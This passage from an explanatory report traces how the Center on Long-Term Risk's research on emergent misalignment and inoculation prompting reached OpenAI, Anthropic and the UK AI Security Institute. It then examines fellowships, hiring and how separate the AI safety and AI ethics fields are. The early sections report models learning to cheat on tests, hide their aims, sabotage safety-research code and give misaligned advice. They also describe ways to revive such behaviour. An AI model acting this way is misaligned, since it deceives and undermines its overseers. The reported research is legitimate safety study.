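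With the request in place, the model has almost nothing left to learn about speaking Spanish, but it still learns to use capitals because the request doesn't lead it to expect them.

The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code, reward hacking and odd artistic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Anders Woodruff of CLR had found that even training on such tastes could make a model misaligned. In all three cases the models learned the narrow behavior but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not its flaws did not help, so the meaning of the request mattered. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that in a separate test on three smaller models, a strong version of the method cut misaligned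 answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

But Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could bring the bad behavior back fairly easily, even "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues, with Tan among them, showed that sentences built like the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even when they meant the opposite. They found the same weakness in a simpler remedy, diluting bad examples with good ones. When a fifth of the examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, so a company that ran only those tests would have thought the model was safe. When a prompt asked it to format its answer like code, it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time.

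Two CLR researchers who co-wrote the original paper also questioned why the method works. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) pointed out that a model may tie everything it learns to any sentence that appears throughout training, so removing the sentence would weaken good and bad habits alike. Riché and Warncke repeated experiments from seven earlier setups with irrelevant sentences added, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, and some of these sentences also reduced misalignment. When they varied the wording of the inoculation prompt for insecure code, its benefit vanished. They concluded that, at least in some cases, part of the reported effect came from the change of prompt between training and testing, but they could not say how much. They had used weaker models and only one training run for each result.

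Inoculation prompting has also failed on harder problems. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that none of the prompts tested worked cleanly on a data set of realistic reward hacks. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a model trained with the method rarely learns to correct a user's false claim, a task that requires it to give the right answer as well as stop agreeing.

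### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

The clearest follow-up came from OpenAI in June 2025, four months after the original preprint. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explicitly builds on Betley's study. The researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong answers in one field at a time. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, which is closer to how companies now train their systems, produced similar results.

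OpenAI's researchers also looked for a cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern became much stronger in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. Adding the pattern to a normal model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them. Further training on 120 examples of secure code brought one model's measured misalignment back to zero.

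*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), published at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, provides good evidence that something like a persona plays a part in emergent misalignment. It also uses CLR's work in the fullest sense, since the researchers had to understand the result to extend it. OpenAI continued the work in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. OpenAI's first report came out before CLR had published its general case for studying personas, so CLR may have learned from OpenAI as well.

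Anthropic's connection to inoculation prompting is less direct. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same technique at the same time through Anthropic's fellowship program, and their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, credits Tan and colleagues with the name. When they trained models on coding solutions that cheated on the tests, adding a request to cheat in the training prompts reduced how much the models learned to cheat. They also found that the method sometimes made models more willing to obey harmful requests, and that developers have to know in advance which behavior they want to prevent.

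The two groups knew of each other, though neither paper was a response to the other. Tan announced both papers in a single post on the day they came out, and his paper thanks Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the other.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a test in conditions much closer to real training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but also began to hide its aims and tried to sabotage code for the safety study itself. Strict warnings against cheating made this wider misbehavior worse, while telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced it. Anthropic said it already used that technique when training Claude.

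Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists emergent misalignment among the possible sources of danger and links to the original paper. It describes inoculation prompting as a backup to checking training tasks for loopholes and monitoring the data. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic also used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training.

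Anthropic's use of the technique is weaker evidence of CLR's influence than OpenAI's follow-up, because Anthropic's own fellows had developed it independently and the company would probably have had it without CLR. CLR shared the work on emergent misalignment with others, but the resulting paper gave the company a name for a danger it now checks for.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part from the beginning. David Africa of the institute co-wrote the CLR paper, and the institute lists the work by Tan and colleagues among its own research. Africa and Holmes later tried to stop users from bringing the bad behavior back. They replaced the English request with a new token, an item in the model's vocabulary that no user can type, and removed the token before deployment. When given the English request, Qwen models trained on reckless sports advice produced misaligned answers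 32% of the time after an earlier form of inoculation and 0.1% of the time after theirs. Their method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and attackers who had the weights of the other two models could recover part of the bad behavior.

That earlier form came from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz et al., 2026), which mixed in clean examples so that models would keep the habits their developers wanted. It cited CLR's original paper and later work on adapters, as well as the forum post by Riché and Warncke.

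### CLR's program in 2026

In 2026 CLR's researchers worked on the weaknesses that they and others had found. In *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the written request with an adapter, a small removable addition to the model. They trained the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, attached it while a second adapter learned the task, and removed it before anyone used the model. This left no written request for a user to repeat. When Africa and Holmes tested the method on sports advice, it made the bad behavior harder to trigger in two of three models, but it also erased the trait they had wanted to keep.

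The research has brought CLR more collaborators, though its own team remains small. CLR had hoped to hire three researchers in 2025, and its annual review mentions one, Tan, who came through its fellowship. In May 2026 Tan began a sabbatical, which may become permanent, with the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. Vili Kohonen joined CLR in June. In the first half of 2026, CLR also led three projects with 15 participants in an outside mentoring program, and Warncke contributed to a study led by Truthful AI on how a model's own values affect its answers. Johannes Treutlein, who co-led that study, had earlier written papers on decision theory with CLR.

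### Why outsiders took up this work

CLR had planned to make its research easier for outsiders to follow, and outsiders then used it, as the isolation explanation predicts. But CLR's language was only one of several changes. Other laboratories could repeat the new experiments quickly, and CLR had chosen the topic partly for its appeal to collaborators. CLR did the work with Truthful AI and other partners. Language models had also become the main product of the companies CLR wanted to reach, so those companies had a practical reason to learn what could go wrong in fine-tuning.

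An older CLR project suggests that familiar language and methods were not enough to get companies to take up the research. The 2021 paper by Stastny and colleagues on bargaining experiments also used machine learning terms, had an outside co-author, Allan Dafoe, and appeared at two workshops of a major conference. It is not known to have led to anything like OpenAI's follow-up, though companies had little reason at the time to care about bargaining between AI systems.

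Researchers also found less accessible work when they needed it. Riché and Warncke published their critique as a forum post, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues cited it, as did Africa and Holmes. Anthropic's fellows discovered inoculation prompting independently, which shows that people outside CLR wanted a solution to the same problem. On balance, the evidence suggests that outsiders used this research because it helped with their own work. Clear writing probably made the research easier to use, but nobody has tested how much this mattered.

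The first users, safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, had long had ties to the community around CLR. Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for the inoculation research. Referees in the wider field also accepted the work, which was published in *Nature* and at ICML and ICLR. For ICLR, the title of *Inoculation Prompting* was changed to the more modest claim that the method can "reduce" a trait rather than "suppress" it.

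### Whether the concern about suffering came with the results

CLR's results reached the large AI companies without its concern about s-risks. The main text of the paper by Tan and colleagues does not mention s-risks and presents the method as a way to control what a model learns. OpenAI wanted to understand how training in one area affects behavior in others and to detect problems early. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview concentrates on dangers such as an AI sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code or escaping the company's control. Distrust of CLR's ethics evidently did not stop people from using its experiments, but because the papers left the ethics out, nobody can tell whether mentioning it would have deterred readers.

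A technique that prevents malicious personas could serve CLR's aim of reducing the risk of extreme suffering even if the company using it has never considered that risk. But researchers' motives affect what they measure. OpenAI's misalignment score is the percentage of answers that a second model judges misaligned, so an answer that recommends fraud can count the same as one that expresses pleasure in cruelty. Someone worried about s-risks would want to know how much of the remaining misbehavior is spiteful, even if the total is close to zero.

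CLR's work on that question has had less visible results. It tested whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other settings, but had not published the findings by December 2025. In mid-2026 it decided to narrow its research on personas to malevolent ones, the part of the subject closest to its original concern.

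## How reading lists and fellowships shape who is hired

CLR hired Daniel Tan, who led its work on inoculation prompting, after he took part in its summer fellowship. This is a common way into AI safety. People read a few books and forum posts, take a course, win a place in a training program, and apply to organizations whose staff may already know them. These programs could spread an organization's ideas to outsiders or mostly select people who already accept those ideas.

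### A study of how newcomers join

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, and four colleagues began studying the people who work on AI safety. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They wanted to know what holds this community together and helps it grow.

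Ahmed explained in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the team started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, had created the fund, which closed in 2022 when his company FTX went bankrupt. The team also looked at the career site 80,000 Hours. Many of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. These people tended to have read the same books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

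Ahmed and her colleagues examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and claimed that these four activities reinforce one another. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. Discussions there persuade the student to make a career of reducing AI risk, and the student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums after work. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can make such a career seem urgent, and prizes can pay newcomers to try the problems. Ahmed added on the podcast that groups in the community run opinion polls on AI risk and give the results to journalists and policymakers, which brings the subject to people who have never seen the forums.

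People can take part without sharing the outlook. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast interview, Ahmed recalled people in effective altruism clothing who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. She also mentioned computer science professors who used Future Fund money to take a term off teaching and thought of the money as an ordinary grant.

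The paper drew three comments when someone linked it on LessWrong. The only real objection was that the opening pages described the team's work without making the main finding clear. That is partly fair. The abstract does claim that several communities have merged into one, but it gives little of the evidence.

The choice of material is a more serious weakness, because anyone who starts from one donor's grants will find people with ties to that donor. The paper appeared in a special issue of critical work on AI. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's two editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. The other editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers elsewhere had thought some of the papers were too negative or generalized too much about people. Review by sympathetic colleagues may produce useful comments, but it is much like the arrangement that critics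 of the Alignment Forum object to.

A qualitative study like this one can establish that a route into the field exists and show how it works, but it cannot measure how many people take the route or how many would have reached the same job without it. It is also weak evidence that the community is a single one. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on AI safety, tropical diseases and cultured meat, and described their ambitions to direct research as "various and contested". Ahmed herself thought the community was using institutions such as think tanks and philanthropies as their designers had intended, and did not accuse it of distorting them.

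By 2025 Ahmed was describing the result as an "epistemic monoculture", according to Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), an announcement of a talk. People with the same training may overlook the same mistakes, so it matters whether anyone else checks their results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. But ten papers is a very small sample, and a paper that reports something new can hardly cite a replication of it. The original paper on emergent misalignment would fail by this measure, although OpenAI repeated and extended the work within months.

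### What newcomers read

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has changed its courses along with its research. Its *Winter 2024 CLR Foundations Course* covered the safety of many interacting AI systems, AI governance, how to form beliefs, malevolent or fanatical actors, and which s-risks to work on first. The more recent *CLR Fundamentals Program* keeps all five subjects and adds model personas and safe Pareto improvements. Newcomers therefore now learn about two subjects that outsiders can also study for reasons other than CLR's.

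The courses still lead participants further into the same community. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) refers people interested in other s-risks to an introductory course by the Center for Reducing Suffering, which shares CLR's ethics. CLR also offered seminars for those who had finished the course or had a similar background, according to its *CLR Foundations Course*.

In Princeton POLARIS Lab's *COS 598A*, a university course on AI safety and alignment, the first subject after the introduction is how to stop an adversary from misusing a model. Students must state the hypothesis they are testing, outline their data, models and measures, and summarize any pilot work. CLR's introduction begins instead with how advanced AI might be involved in creating vast suffering, which nobody can test directly. Graduates of the two courses could both say they had studied AI safety and still have trouble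 following each other's work.

Reading lists on longtermism overlap more. One example is the overlap between the first ten entries in the longtermism and existential risks section of Richard Ngo's *EA reading list* (2020) and six optional readings from the Global Priorities Institute's *Global Priorities Research* (2022), an Oxford philosophy syllabus.

| | Ngo, August 2020 | Oxford, October 2022 |
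|---|---|---|
| Entries counted | 10 | 6 |
| Entries by Ord, MacAskill or Beckstead | 4 | 3 |
| Entries by Bostrom | 4 | 0 |
| Texts on both lists | *The Precipice* | *The Precipice* |

Ord, William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead are the only authors on both lists, but they wrote seven of the 16 entries. Venues are harder to compare because Ngo gives only authors, titles and years. Five of the six Oxford readings are books or parts of books, and the sixth is a working paper from the institute.

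The two lists are a small sample from neighboring subjects, and neither is an introduction to AI safety. The Oxford syllabus grew out of a course that MacAskill helped teach, so its overlap with Ngo's list does not show that outsiders independently chose the same authors. Teachers may have picked the clearest texts, which would fit the merit explanation. The selection still affects which disagreements newcomers meet first. Ngo's tenth entry, by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, argues that reducing the risk of extinction has positive expected value, which pessimists about the future dispute.

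### Where CLR's fellows and staff went

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has run a summer fellowship every year since 2020. Fellows spend about two months on a research project, usually in London, with a supervisor and a salary of £4,925 a month. According to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship*, the main purpose is to help fellows' careers, and CLR also accepts experienced researchers who do not put s-risks first. Most of the researchers CLR hired over the last four years had been fellows.

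Some fellows seem to have become interested in s-risks during the fellowship. Niels Warncke, who now leads CLR's experiments, said that he first seriously engaged with the subject as a fellow. Hiring people who already agreed therefore does not fully explain a shared outlook among CLR's staff, though people with no sympathy for that outlook would probably not have applied.

CLR lists seven former fellows and what they did next. The table below also includes another former fellow, Michael Aird, and several former staff of CLR, its parent charity or MIRI.

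| Destination | People |
|---|---|
| CLR staff | Nicolas Macé, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke |
| Grants from CLR's own fund | Julia Karbing, Megan Kinniment-Williams |
| Organizations with a similar outlook or the same donor | Michael Aird (Rethink Priorities); Jesse Clifton and Stefan Torges (Macroscopic Ventures); Lewis Hammond (Cooperative AI Foundation, part-time) |
| Universities | Lewis Hammond and Francis Rhys Ward, who continued their doctorates |
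| AI companies | Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI), Evan Hubinger of MIRI (Anthropic) |
| Governments | None |

Five of the seven examples from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) stayed with CLR or lived on its grants. The two doctoral students had started their degrees before the fellowship, so their universities had not hired them because of it. In its appeal for 2023, CLR also said that junior researchers had gone from the fellowship to the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy, all of which it called longtermist. These moves show that CLR's training is useful to other longtermist organizations, but they are weak evidence of its usefulness to anyone else.

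Researchers who move to AI companies join employers whose views differ more from those of the organizations they left, though perhaps not as much as it seems. Kokotajlo, who had been a lead researcher at CLR, joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022. He said he was mostly forecasting AI progress, which is easier to do inside an AI company. OpenAI gained someone who knew CLR's work well, but it may not have wanted research on s-risks. Hubinger's case is clearer because he continued to study the danger of learned deception at Anthropic, where colleagues already shared his concern.

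There is less evidence about governments. Tan says his fellowship led to a long-term collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, through which CLR's work could reach government without anyone changing jobs. Donors can also pay for people to work in public offices. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. If a donor pays the salary, a placement is weaker evidence that the office wanted the fellow's ideas.

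### MATS and its wider set of employers

MATS, a training program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, has closer links to companies and governments. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. The 2026 summer program lasted 12 weeks and gave each fellow $15,000 plus housing, meals and a computing budget. In its call for applications, MATS said that 446 fellows had taken part over four years, that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded organizations in the field.

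The money comes from the same few donors. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, lists MATS, 80,000 Hours, university groups and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, among the projects the funder has supported. A student could therefore learn about AI risk from one grantee, get career advice from a second and train with a third. This supports Ahmed's claim that the activities reinforce one another, although a funder that wanted more people in a neglected field would fund the same activities whatever the quality of its ideas.

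About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers, or 5.5%. For the first time, MATS reviewed applications centrally before mentors saw them. On the track for experimental research, its formula was

$$0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

where $R$ is research skill, $T$ technical skill and $S$ soft skills. The multiplier $m$ is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

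Take two applicants who score 80 out of 100 on everything (the scores are made up). The one with direct experience gets 80, and the one with distant experience gets 64. Even with a perfect score for research skill, the second applicant would reach only

$$0.50 \times 0.60 \times 100 + 0.35 \times 80 + 0.15 \times 80 = 70$$

The formula favors people who have already found the field, and some of them will have found it through the courses and forums. But it does not measure anyone's ethics, and a university researcher who has published on the right subject could count as having direct experience.

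It is hard to say how many MATS alumni have moved to AI companies and how many to nonprofits. A survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 replies, but the published breakdown is unreliable. It puts 94% of the latest group at AI safety organizations and 100% at companies building the most advanced AI, so these can't be separate categories. A writer on the EA Forum reviewed 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 4.5% of the people worked at such companies outside their safety teams and that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. The writer worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and called the results only roughly right.

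### Why acquaintances have an advantage

Alumni were asked in the MATS survey what they had gained, and 32 named better research or technical skills. Another 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 named professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered most. Skill was in fact the most common single answer, but the other three together received 75 mentions. (One person could give several answers.)

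Alex Altair found it easier to take on people he knew for his new team, Dovetail. When a stranger applies, he told Transformer, he thinks, "Well, now I have to vet you." A small team may not have time to vet dozens of strangers. It already knows an acquaintance's past work and character, so choosing that person can be sensible even if one of the strangers is a better candidate.

This can still harm the field as a whole, because outsiders with useful skills lose jobs to people the employer happens to have met, and then have fewer chances to meet the next employer. Transformer reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, while its founder and several researchers came from AI companies. People with relevant experience were scarce and most of them likely knew each other, so these hires don't show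 that METR chose friends over better applicants.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that employers had also become extremely selective, while promising candidates were unable to enter the field. AI automation was making the problem worse by raising the standard that candidates had to meet. MATS proposed, among other things, that mentors all evaluate fellows in the same way, which would let an employer compare two fellows it didn't know without knowing either mentor.

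### Why alumni lists overstate transfer

Organizations name the alumni who did well. CLR's seven examples come from seven summers of fellowships and are there to attract applicants. Surveys have a similar problem, since people who are pleased with a program and still work in the field are more likely to answer. Suppose that 90% of MATS's 123 respondents worked in AI safety but only 60% of its other alumni did. With 446 alumni in all, the true share would be

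$$\frac{0.90 \times 123 + 0.60 \times 323}{446} \approx 68\%$$

Even an accurate share would not measure what the program had changed, because selective programs choose people who were likely to succeed anyway. If, to use made-up numbers again, 80 of every 100 alumni work in AI safety but 65 would have done so without the program, it accounts for 15 of those careers. In an earlier survey by MATS, 10% of alumni said that the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These figures rely on the alumni's own guesses about what would otherwise have happened. CLR has acknowledged that it has not systematically assessed how much it changed its former fellows' careers.

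MATS is well placed to find out because its mentors rank applicants and put some on a waiting list. It could compare people who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one. A large gap a few years later would suggest that the program itself mattered. But many of the rejected applicants may join other fellowships, in which case the comparison would measure only the advantage of MATS over its alternatives.

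### What a hire can carry

Alumni lists can also miss some of a fellowship's influence. Aird, the former fellow who became a research manager at Rethink Priorities, drew on how CLR had run its fellowship when he helped design another and began managing people. Outsiders know this only because he said so in a testimonial for CLR's fundraising, since people don't cite a way of supervising researchers.

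Hires may matter more for CLR than for most organizations because it leaves so much of its research unpublished. CLR said that a significant majority of one team's work in 2022 had not yet reached its intended audience. Someone who moves to another employer can raise such ideas in a meeting or use them to decide which project to start, and their new colleagues may never learn where the ideas came from.

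An organization can lose knowledge when a researcher leaves for another employer. Kokotajlo thought that CLR knew less about AI forecasting after he left, and he had not written down many of his ideas about acausal cooperation. He kept working with his former colleagues, mentored summer fellows and planned a research retreat on acausal cooperation, so those ideas continued to circulate around CLR. There is no record of whether anyone at OpenAI took an interest in them.

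## How separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both try to prevent harm from AI, but they have different conferences, vocabulary and outlooks. A researcher who moves from CLR to OpenAI, by contrast, stays within AI safety. The separation between the two fields is easier to measure than the isolation of one small organization, because there are thousands of papers to count.

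### What each field studies and what it holds against the other

In this debate, *AI safety* mostly means keeping control of very capable systems. Its researchers study how models might deceive people, how systems fail in unfamiliar situations and whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. *AI ethics* is mostly about harms that people already suffer, for example when hiring software repeats old prejudices against women. Safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests the system serves and what inequalities its training data reflects.

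The disagreement became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. According to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), other researchers working on AI's harms criticized the letter for focusing on speculative risks and disregarding damage the industry was already doing. That June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both.

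Some critics argue that because money, talent and regulators' time are limited, talk of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) distracts from AI's present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) split this argument into two steps. First, such talk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment in AI. Second, these effects draw attention away from present harms. They questioned both steps, arguing that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then made people worry about extinction, and that more investment need not stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

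*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi that also counts against a simple version of the charge. Participants who encountered stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. Funding differs from concern, however, because a foundation can't give the same money to two projects. Whether safety grants reduce funding for ethics research depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who cares mainly about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics.

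Safety researchers complain that some ethics proposals are hard to put into practice. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that an engineer may not know what to change in a model or its training in response to a call for "justice" or "inclusivity". An ethics researcher can answer that the right remedy is sometimes a law or a decision not to use the system.

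Each side also distrusts the other. Bristow and his co-authors report that ethics researchers see the safety community as a cloistered group from elite universities who worry about extinction because biased software is unlikely to harm them. Safety researchers object that their critics call them alarmists or pseudo-religious instead of answering their arguments.

### Counting who writes papers with whom

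One way to measure the distance between two fields is to look at who writes papers together. *Homophily* is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Imagine five safety researchers and five ethics researchers, with a link between any two who have written a paper together. Six links join two safety researchers, four join two ethics researchers, and two cross between the fields. Homophily is then

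$$\frac{6+4}{6+4+2} \approx 83\%$$

Of the eight links that involve a safety researcher, six (75%) stay within safety, compared with four of the six links (67%) that involve an ethics researcher and stay within ethics.

The 83% should be compared with the share of links that would stay within a field if people ignored fields when choosing co-authors. With five safety researchers and five ethics researchers, 20 of the 45 possible pairs are within a field, so that share would be about 44%. With eight safety researchers and two ethics researchers, it would be 64%, because most possible co-authors would be in safety.

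Roytburg and Miller applied this measure to 12 conferences on AI, language processing, and AI ethics and trustworthiness. They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test on 225 papers they had labeled by hand, the keywords matched most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, so they used a language model to filter the remaining papers based on their titles and abstracts. This left 6,442.

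A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the rest were mixed. Authors were labeled the same way, using the combined scores of all their papers. The author network includes only people with at least two papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

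Homophily among the authors was 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These figures are very close to those in the made-up network. Roytburg and Miller compared the result with networks in which they had randomly shuffled the labels or rewired the links, and found that chance was a very unlikely explanation.

### How much of the gap comes from the method

The keywords define the groups, so differences in vocabulary are built into the result. Two teams that study the same failure but describe it in different words can be sorted into different fields. The keywords also don't identify people's outlooks. The safety list contains "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem", which come from MIRI's circle, but also ordinary engineering terms such as "testing" and "AI robustness". Many of the authors it picks out may never have thought about extinction. In the survey of experts' vocabulary,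 a third of respondents had either never heard of the alignment problem or only heard of it.

The labels also make the 83.1% hard to interpret. The three homophily figures fit together only if every counted link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, as in the made-up network:

$$\frac{0.735}{0.265} + \frac{0.682}{0.318} \approx 4.92 \qquad \frac{4.92}{4.92+1} \approx 83.1\%$$

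The 4.92 figure is the number of links within a field for every link between fields. Under the labeling rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. The links between fields must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation assigned to one field, perhaps by which keywords were more common in their work. So the 83.1% cannot be what Roytburg and Miller describe, the share of collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one field.

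Joint papers also make their authors look alike. If two people write a safety paper together, its keywords shift both their labels toward safety, even if their other work has little in common. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it removes the connection between a paper and its authors' labels. A stricter test would label each co-author using only the papers they wrote without the other.

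Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, which seems hard to square with two closed communities. But a single keyword from the other list is enough to make someone mixed, so the figure overstates how many people do serious work in both fields. Random choice gives a useful comparison. If someone's two papers were a random draw from the whole collection, the chance that the author would be mixed is

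$$1 - (0.446^2 + 0.459^2) \approx 59\%$$

where the two numbers are the shares of pure safety and pure ethics papers. People with more than two papers would be mixed even more often. The actual 51% is lower, so authors do specialize, though much less strictly than the headline figure suggests.

### How much the fields depend on a few people

If Alice has written a paper with Bob, and Bob has written one with Carol, then Alice is two steps from Carol. Roytburg and Miller found that the 1% of authors with the most links, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The top 5% lay on 88.1%. (The paper's abstract attributes this last result to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.)

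However, well-connected people lie on many paths in any network. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% on 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. The paper describes the connections between the fields as unusually fragile because the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero when the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors, but the same happened in both kinds of randomized network.

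The share of pairs within a given number of steps is more informative:

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of the pairs across the two fields were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. This is a moderate gap, with about a fifth fewer connected pairs than chance would produce. At the same distance, pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be connected than pairs across the fields. Ethics researchers may work in smaller groups that seldom write with each other, which would separate them from one another as well as from safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between the cross-field figure and the average for pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant.

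AI safety also depends on a small group of people to connect researchers within the field. *What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by two social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers. Less than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter who most often connected others. This is partly a result of the method, since only people with at least two papers in the collection could be in this group. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers but were less central than elite universities because more of their collaboration was internal, so even large, widely read companies can be insular. The students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists the community already used, and commenters warned that a larger collection might give different results.

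### What co-authorship leaves out

These findings don't measure whether safety and ethics researchers read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship because a citation can mean many things, while writing a paper together shows real involvement. They acknowledged that they had measured social separation and that ideas might still pass between the fields. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites the study as evidence about citation patterns, although it measured co-authorship. People in one field can cite, fund or hire people in the other without writing a paper with them, so the study provides little evidence about most forms of transfer between the fields.

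The study also provides very little direct evidence about MIRI or CLR. Its collection leaves out preprints and forums, where both organizations have published much of their work, and begins in 2020, after most of MIRI's technical papers. The emergent misalignment paper appeared at ICML in 2025, but that year's proceedings were not yet available for the study. The 12 conferences covered also do not include the one that accepted the first paper on safe Pareto improvements. An organization could have reached many outsiders through these channels and still be missing from the network.

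### Where the two fields study the same problems

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at how AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss the other field. They published a first version in March and a revised one in October, based on 3,555 papers. A language model rated each paper, except 19 with no full text available, on whether it seriously engaged with the other field's positions and whether it combined the concerns of both.

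| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 |
| Confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |
| Coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the total. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Open confrontation, which dominated the public argument in 2023, appears in fewer than 1% of papers and is more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers.

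The counts for the small categories are less certain than the count for the large one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare groups, but only 100 of the disengaged ones. If 2% of the disengaged papers were really bridging papers, there would be about 67 more bridging papers, more than doubling the reported 59. They also left out work that calls itself "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into safety research. Leaving it out probably made the gap between safety and ethics look wider.

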